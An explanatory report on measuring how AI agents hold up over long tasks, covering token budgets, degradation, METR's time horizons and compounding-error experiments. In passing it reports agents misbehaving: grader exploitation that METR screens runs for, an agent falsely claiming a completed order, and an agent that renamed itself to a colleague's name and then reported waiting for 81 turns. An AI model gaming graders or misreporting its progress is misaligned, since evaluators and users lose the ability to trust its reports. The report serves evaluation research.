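# Measuring how AI agents hold up over long tasks

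## What counts as a long run and what can be measured in it

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Some agents now work for hours or days at a stretch. Researchers who test them on such runs want to know whether the rate of useful work holds, whether its quality falls, and what runs out first. They first have to decide what counts as "long", which isn't obvious.

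### One run, step by step

A language model only reads and writes text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates that 200,000 tokens make about 500 pages. The software around the model, called the harness (some researchers write "scaffold"), supplies its tools, manages the text it sees and enforces limits. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that how long a task an agent can finish often depends more on the harness than on the model. A test score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

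Suppose a school caretaker asks an agent to order a new boiler pump for under £400. The harness sends the model this request and a list of tools: a file reader, a web search, an email account and an order form. The model writes a call to the file reader for the boiler's inventory sheet, and the harness opens the file and adds its contents to the conversation. An action and its result make up one step. The model searches for the part number in step two, emails three suppliers in steps three to five, waits for their replies in step six, and orders the cheapest pump in step seven. It reads the confirmation in step eight and reports in step nine that it has finished. The whole attempt is a run, and the record of it is a trajectory.

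In the standard loop of Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a run continues until the model calls a special "submit" tool. If the model stops calling tools without submitting, the harness sends it a message telling it to continue or submit. AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents this loop.

An agent may submit and still fail, for example by reporting that it has ordered the pump when no order exists. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has a similar case in which a flight-booking agent announces a booking, and the right check is to look for the reservation in the database. A run may also hit a limit before the agent submits. AISI's *Setting Limits* lists caps on clock time, working time, messages, calls to the model, tokens and dollars. When a run reaches one of them, the harness stops the agent and scores whatever is there, "nearly always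 as 'incorrect'".

Another limit is the model's context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can take into account at once, including its own reply. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it is a million tokens for recent Claude models and 200,000 for older ones. The model has access to earlier steps only through the text that the harness sends, so the harness resends the growing conversation at every step. Once the conversation no longer fits in the window, the run has reached context exhaustion. Inspect's standard loop ends there by default. Evaluators can instead switch on compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that the run can continue. AISI sets it to begin when the window is 90% full. Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can drop a detail whose importance only shows later.

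### Rulers for length

The boiler-pump run was short when measured in human working time. A school secretary might need half an hour for the task, not counting the wait for replies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses human working time for its "time horizon", the length of task at which METR predicts that an agent succeeds at a stated rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this figure measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time an agent spends on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete.

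The run also had few dependent steps. It had nine steps in total, but the three emails did not depend on one another, so the longest sequence that had to happen in order was seven steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation ended at only 18,000 tokens, or 45 pages. But the run was long in clock time, because the suppliers took two days to answer. If a program wrote the suppliers' replies and skipped the waiting, those two days would be simulated and would pass in a few minutes.

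One different detail can change this order. If the inventory sheet lacks the part number and the agent has to read a 1,000-page manual, the run is still short in steps, gaining only one or two, but it grows by about 400,000 tokens, twice what a 200,000-token context window holds.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run for which measures of length differ just as widely. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then download it and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting. The run contained 98 actions and lasted 22 minutes, but the agent made only two changes outside itself, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, and those were the changes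 that mattered.

That run also shows why the number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of a task's length. The same researchers note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task's "intrinsic horizon", the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight. By this measure, a simple task is still short even if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one part. So if longer runs fail more often, they may be long because the agent was failing.

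Chen and colleagues describe a related confusion between three terms. "Long-horizon" describes a task that needs many steps, "long-context" describes a model that can attend to many tokens, and "long-term memory" describes a system that keeps information from one step or session to the next. Any of these can occur without the others. A harness can get a model with a small context window through a long task by summarising earlier steps, and a model with a very large window may still start each session with no memory of previous ones.

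A long task also differs from a collection of short ones because its steps depend on each other. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could solve them in parallel within the hour. An agent with a 1% error rate would get about 990 of them right, but the same error rate would make failure almost certain in a chain of a thousand steps where each depends on the one before. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that only make sense in light of earlier attempts.

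The thousand problems are still useful if one agent works through all of them in a single run. The difficulty stays the same throughout, so if the agent slows down or makes more mistakes, the cause must be something other than the problems. For some questions, a long run of short tasks is the best setup.

### Three agents with the same score

Throughput is the amount of useful work an agent completes per hour, step, token or dollar. Degradation is a fall in the rate or quality of work as a run goes on, with the difficulty of the work held constant. Difficulty has to be held constant because any agent will slow down towards the end of a run if the hard items come last.

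Budget exhaustion is the end of a run that has used up its allowance of tokens, time or money. It is easy to confuse with context exhaustion because both involve running out of tokens, but the two can arrive at very different moments. Take again an agent that adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation at each step. Because the harness re-sends everything, the model processes 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second, and 2,000 × n at step n. The total after n steps is

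2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n × (n + 1).

If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation and the model reprocesses the whole conversation every time, a budget of 500,000 tokens runs out during step 22. The conversation then holds only 44,000 tokens, about a fifth of a 200,000-token window. With a large enough budget, the window would fill at step 100, after the model had processed about 10 million tokens.

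AISI's software also lets evaluators count only the tokens that the model writes. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step, the same 500,000-token limit allows a thousand steps, though the run needs compaction because the context window fills long before then. Two laboratories that both report "a 500,000-token limit" may therefore have run tests of very different lengths.

Now suppose that three agents work for ten hours through a long list of equal items, and that each finishes 60.

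| Items finished in hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Cut off | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Fading | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 60 |

Each of these agents averages 6 items an hour over ten hours. That average describes the steady agent fairly, and an evaluator could reasonably expect it to finish about 6 more in hour eleven.

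The cut-off agent never worked at its average rate. It worked at 12 an hour for five hours and then ran out of tokens, so its zeros are due to the token allowance. The natural next test is to repeat the run with a larger allowance, since the evaluator has seen only five hours of work and doesn't know whether the agent would have kept up 12 an hour.

The fading agent averaged 9 items an hour in the first half and 3 in the second. It still had tokens and time, and the items were no harder, so this is degradation. Extra hours would add very little, so an evaluator would do better to look for the cause, which might be a context window filling up with old results or an early mistake that the agent keeps having to work around.

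Which agent looks best depends on when the evaluator stops the test. After five hours, the steady agent has completed 30 items, the one about to be cut off 60, and the fading one 45, so the steady agent is last. After ten hours, all three are tied. If the test ran for twenty hours with ample tokens and the patterns continued, the steady agent would reach 120, the formerly cut-off agent 240, and the fading one would stay at about 60. If the test had been pass or fail, with a pass mark of 100 items, all three would have failed at ten hours, and an evaluator who saw only that result might have blamed low ability for all three failures.

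Hourly counts aren't enough on their own. If every item uses the same number of tokens and the steady agent had the same allowance as the cut-off one, the steady agent has also just run out and will complete nothing in hour eleven. Only a log of token use would show that. An agent may also seem to slow down because the company serving the model is overloaded and makes it wait. For this reason, AISI's software keeps a separate count of working time that excludes waits such as those for rate-limited requests. If items per hour decline but items per step do not, the servers are the more likely cause. Someone also has to check that the 60 items are right, since an agent can keep up its speed while its work gets worse.

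Reruns can separate the explanations fairly well. The evaluator can give the agent an item from hour ten in a new run, with an empty context window and plenty of tokens. If the agent fails repeatedly, it probably lacks the ability. If it finishes the item as quickly as it finished items in hour one, something about the long run was slowing it down. If the agent carries on as before when the evaluator raises the limit on the original run, it had stopped because it reached that limit.

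In practice the categories bleed into one another, mostly because a context window does harm before it is full. Anthropic's engineers describe "context rot", a gradual loss of accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows, so an agent can degrade on its way to context exhaustion. There are odder effects too. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the engineers recall that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit. They added resets to the harness to deal with this, and then found that the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not do it. Someone reading only the scores would have seen unfinished work and blamed the model's ability. (Sonnet 4.5 is one of two Claude models that receive a running count of their remaining tokens, which may have had something to do with it.)

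### What a test that stops early can miss

Evaluators set long tasks largely for safety reasons. They want to know what an agent could do unsupervised, in a cyberattack for example, and a test with too small a token budget can make a capable agent look harmless. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. "The Last Ones" is a practice network for simulated attacks that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours to complete.

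The error is systematic, because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with human working time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. (These figures are loose; on the fitted curve, a task that takes a human sixty times as long needs at most about sixty times the tokens.) A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tend to be the ones a safety evaluator cares about most. For the newest models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to about 14.

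A bigger budget does not always reveal more. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind part of AISI's account. Scores in mathematics and cybersecurity kept climbing well past the usual budgets, but AISI saw every model level off within the usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. They also warn that a score can seem to level off because the test caps the number of turns or the time. Evaluators have begun to check for this. METR checks its finished runs to see whether the model had enough tokens, and AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to define the smallest one beyond which a model's performance stops improving.

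A test that stops early can also overstate an agent's reliability. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave models a chain of look-ups in which each result reveals where to look next. The open model Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every trial at two and four steps, but in only about one in eight at sixteen, so a test that ended at four steps would have made it look fully reliable. Across the longer runs in the study, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of the run to 44% in the last. Some of that fall may come from early errors that made every later step wrong, which would not be degradation in the strict sense. The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight, since the work would be wrong in either case.

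## METR's time horizon: task length in human working time

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR calculates it from how long skilled people took to complete a set of tasks and how often agents succeeded at the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since extended the set of tasks twice, partly because newer agents were solving most of them.

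### Timing people, then running agents

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks and graded every attempt with software. The shortest 66 are single questions that take a person seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks that take a person between a minute and about 30 hours. The other seven are eight-hour machine-learning research tasks from a suite called RE-Bench. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person about 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip.

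To time a task, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then calculates the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), rather than the ordinary average of two and a half.

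The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, and only those count toward the mean. One of the paper's main authors later explained in a note for METR that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But leaving out failures loses information, because someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six hours. For tasks with no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time.

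These people start each task with no prior context, so a company's own staff, who know the code, would usually be quicker. When Kwa and colleagues timed both groups on a few real fixes to METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR therefore recommends reading a "two-hour task" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

To test a new model, METR first tries it on a small practice set, picks a harness that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to its ability. It then launches six independent runs on each real task, each with a token limit and a time limit. Afterwards, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide which to score again.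 The process usually takes a week or two, much of it spent restarting runs after something breaks.

### From pass rates to a horizon

An agent's success rate falls as human time rises, though not smoothly. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which is a standard S-shaped curve for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. A statistical note from METR gives a formula that simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

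Here p is the predicted probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means the probability of success falls more sharply as tasks get longer. METR also gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another, so a family of 16 crossword tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

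Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours. At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4, so (1/4)^(1/β) has to equal 1/5, and β comes out at about 0.86. For a 16-hour task, t/h is 2, and the first formula predicts success about 36% of the time. The rest of the curve looks like this:

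| Human working time of the task | 15 min | 1 h | 1.6 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h | 40 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 95% | 86% | 80% | 64% | 50% | 36% | 20% |

The last column is guesswork, since METR's suite in early 2026 had no task longer than 30 hours. The curve is also hard to trust for very short tasks, where it puts this agent's 99% horizon at a little over two minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons. According to the paper's co-author, measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them flawed. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

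### Why a falling curve is not degradation

The success rates in the table drop from 95% to 36% as tasks lengthen from 15 minutes to 16 hours of human working time. METR stresses that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work. The drop is therefore not evidence that an agent's performance degrades over a long run.

The time horizon curve doesn't show whether an agent got worse during a task, partly because it records each run only as a pass or fail. On the eight-hour graphics-chip task, for example, one agent might never understand how to program the chip, while another might write working code in the first half-hour and break it later after losing track of its own changes. Both runs count as failures, though only the second agent degraded.

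The agent's own run length isn't on the chart either. METR says that agents tend to be faster than people partly because they take fewer actions: they look up less, and often write in one go what a person would write in several attempts. An eight-hour task could therefore produce a shorter run than a one-hour task that needs a lot of trial and error. And difficulty is not constant along the scale, as any test for degradation would require. Longer tasks tend to need rarer skills as well as more work. (Even an agent with the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, and so with no degradation at all, would have a falling curve; with an 8-hour horizon it would succeed on 25% of 16-hour tasks.)

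METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that its success depends more on the particular task than on the task's length. The model had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed every run on about a third of them, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. This counts against the idea that an agent working on a two-hour task goes wrong at random about half the time. It doesn't rule out degradation, because a task that always overfills the context window would also fail every time.

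The runs behind the curve could still be useful for studying degradation. An agent that succeeds after 500 steps has held up that long at least once. With the full trajectories, an evaluator could compare error rates early and late in each run, on steps of similar difficulty. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The first two should help an agent in a long run, but the horizon doesn't isolate their effect, because better knowledge of graphics chips, for example, would raise it too.

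### A trend that outgrew its tasks

The 2025 paper covered 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Extending the trend, Kwa and colleagues calculated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and moved the runs to Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Individual horizons shifted, some of them a lot:

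| Model | 50% horizon, 2025 suite (95% interval) | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |

Older models' time horizons fell and recent models' rose, so the trend line got steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at about 196 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence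 of acceleration both in METR's horizon and in two of three other measures of capability. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models.

Changing the software had a smaller effect. On the 2025 tasks, switching from METR's old software to Inspect raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered o3's from 94 to 78. METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software, probably because its harness happened to suit them.

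The new suite was soon too easy to measure the best models reliably. In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March considered that far too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Cotra describes the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that too few of its tasks still defeat the best models, and reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks with human times above eight hours at least some of the time. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

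METR released a further update on 20 November 2026, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*; the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. It reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. (It also gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original chart. The original figure was seven; four is close to the later figure for models since 2023.)

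Agents did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, but this is much harder for tasks like choosing a research direction. A program could check almost every task in METR's earlier suites, so the earlier time horizons measure performance on the kind of work agents were best trained for. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

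### Loose values and a firmer trend

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR computes these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and runs and refitting the curve to each sample. The upper bound here is about 12 times the lower, which is equivalent to nearly 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The chart therefore can't reliably rank two strong models released a few months apart.

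A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on which tasks are included. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left those out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of RE-Bench tasks caused nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

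The shape of the fitted curve also means that better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few careless failures on very easy tasks make its whole slope shallower, which keeps it higher for long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% sooner. METR also tried several other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizon for recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The 80% figure therefore needs particular caution as a measure of how dependable an agent is.

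The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest therefore probably include many whose times were overestimated, which raises the strongest models' horizons. One correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

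In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how these uncertainties affect the final results. Counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowers them. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

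An error that makes all the human times too short by the same factor doesn't affect doubling times, because they depend only on ratios. If that factor is 2.3, a one-hour horizon is really 2.3 hours and an eight-hour horizon is really 18.4, but they are still three doublings apart. Only an error that changes with task length can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which can't be tested without more data from METR. If so, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows. METR's own estimates for its longest tasks could also be too high or too low, and recent models' horizons depend heavily on those estimates.

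A tenfold increase in human time may also not represent the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks with a flexible curve. In this fit, tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Elsewhere the relationship is close to METR's assumption. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

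On the 228-task suite, GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour, so the best models crossed the flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025. Some of the growth that METR measured in those years may therefore be due to the scale. Fithian's finding is no reason to discount the later growth from one hour to twelve, which lies outside the flat stretch.

All of these horizons are for software and research tasks. A follow-up by METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar pace on more and less messy tasks.

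### Horizons from work inside OpenAI and Google

Research staff at AI companies give agents whatever work they need done, which is a messier test than any benchmark suite. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), tracks how much staff use agents, how they spend their own time, and how much code and how many experiments they produce. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites the follow-up's finding that agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The two claims are compatible,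 since a system can complete some tasks that would take a person several days and still fail at more than half of those that would take a few hours.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report on one of the company's models, finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares data from these companies with the benchmark trend. Naam estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale on 1 September 2026. Naam's central estimates for work inside the companies are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark horizon is 133 and 177 times as long. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares each company's model with a benchmark estimate for the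 same model. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

Much of the gap may come from differences in whose working time is counted. METR's times are for newcomers. If OpenAI's are for its own researchers, who already know the code, the same task would have a much shorter time on OpenAI's scale. Contractors who worked on METR's software took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and dividing 33 by those factors leaves a gap of roughly 2 to 7 times. This extrapolates far from a small sample of software fixes, but it suggests that a large gap can appear even if the benchmark measures ability correctly.

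One of three objections from critics that Naam lists is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Staff sometimes ask for a result that doesn't exist, or for something too confused for anyone to deliver. METR removes such tasks from its suite, because they can lower an agent's 80% horizon far more than its 50% horizon. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, the agent with the 8-hour horizon would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would drop from 96 minutes to 19, while its 50% horizon would drop only from 8 hours to 5.3. If 20% of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon, however good it was.

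OpenAI's numbers loosely fit this pattern. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours. That would be ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes, whereas the ratio in METR's 2025 paper was five. Comparing horizons at 50% would test Naam's argument more fairly, though it would probably still leave a large gap.

Another objection is that ECI, Epoch AI's general index of model capability, may not be the ideal measure. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours comes from converting ECI scores into METR horizons. The 50% horizon is usually about five times the 80% horizon, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours. No task in METR's suite at the start of 2026 took longer than 30 hours, so nobody had tested a model on tasks anywhere near that long. The objection seems valid but limited. Naam has shown that internal data conflict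 with an extrapolation, which is a weaker finding than a conflict with METR's measurements.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders can't tell whether it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the information could help competitors. Anthropic's position matters less for the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare OpenAI and Google with estimates for their own models.

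This doesn't fully answer Naam's point that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend predicts. A difference between newcomers' time and experts' time can't explain the slower growth, since a constant factor doesn't change the doubling time. A change in the work might explain it, because OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If the share of impossible tasks rose from 15% to 18%, the 80% horizon in the example would fall from 19 minutes to under 7 with no change in the agent. Testing agents on a fixed set of internal tasks over several months would show which explanation is right.

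Human help also complicates the comparison. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks in OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour category needed at least one human intervention. (Fortune took those hours to be the time the agents spent, the same confusion METR warns about. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the categories as levels of task difficulty.) METR's agents get no such help during a run. If OpenAI counts these assisted tasks as successes, the horizon of its agents working alone is shorter than the published success rates suggest.

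## Carrying out a known plan for thousands of steps

METR's longer tasks are also harder, so a falling success rate can't show that an agent gets worse as it works. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task whose steps are all about equally easy. They told language models exactly what to do at each step and supplied every fact the models needed, so the models could fail only in carrying out the plan. Models often fail when a simple puzzle is made longer, and some researchers had concluded that models can't reason. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models knew what to do but made mistakes while doing it.

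### A running total

The model receives a dictionary of 100 five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Its running total starts at zero. In each turn, it gets one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to the total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the total falls to −39.

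Sinha and colleagues call a look-up followed by an addition a step, and each exchange with the model a turn. In the main experiment, every turn contained one word, so each turn was one step. The model had to give the total without any written working.

Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model does a given step correctly, and turn accuracy is the same for a whole turn. Both ignore earlier mistakes, so a model that reports 60 instead of 57, then correctly subtracts 96 and reports −36, still gets its latest turn right. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes up to a given step. The horizon length is the first step at which task accuracy drops below a chosen rate, usually 50%. It is a number of steps, unlike METR's horizon, which is an amount of human time.

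The main test covered seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Each model did 100 runs. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer, although the task needed no knowledge that a small model lacked.

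The errors seem to come mainly from keeping a running total while also looking up numbers. Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers, stayed nearly perfect over long runs. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. Formatting mistakes, which also counted as errors, affected roughly one answer in ten, and more for Qwen3-8B, which tried to write out its sums inside the answer. Sinha and colleagues judged that formatting was not the main cause of failure.

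### The compounding law

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and H steps right with probability p^H. The length at which it succeeds half the time is the H for which p^H = 0.5. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

For any other success rate, that rate takes the place of 0.5.

| Success per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
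|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | under 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

When p is close to 1, ln p is very nearly −(1 − p), so the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% takes the 50% length from 69 steps to 138, though the gain looks trivial on a benchmark of single steps. This is the illusion in the paper's title, since scores on short tasks flatten as they approach 100% even though the length of task a model can finish may still be doubling at a steady pace.

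The law assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, that p stays the same throughout the run, and that the model never recovers from an error. Any of these assumptions may be false for real agents.

Errors tend to cluster in particular tasks, so they aren't independent. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99.9% of steps on half of its tasks and 98% on the other half. Its average is 98.95%, and putting that average into the law gives a 35% chance of completing 100 steps. The actual chance is 52%, because the agent completes 90% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones.

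Recovering from errors matters even more. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but immediately repairs nine out of ten errors has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step, so its 50% length is 693 steps rather than 69. Software agents often have the chance to make such repairs, since they can run a test, read the error message and try again. In the running-total test, a repair can't improve task accuracy, because one mistake ends the count.

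The law still describes many results fairly well. Mittal compared three shapes of decline across 36 combinations of model and task. A constant proportional loss per step, as the law predicts, fitted best in 28 of them, though a good fit does not prove the law's assumptions. In the other eight, success held up until some critical length and then dropped sharply.

### Errors that lead to more errors

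In the running-total test, turn accuracy fell as the run went on, so p wasn't constant. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. The conversation might have become too long for the model to handle well, or the model's own earlier mistakes might have made new ones more likely. They call the second effect self-conditioning.

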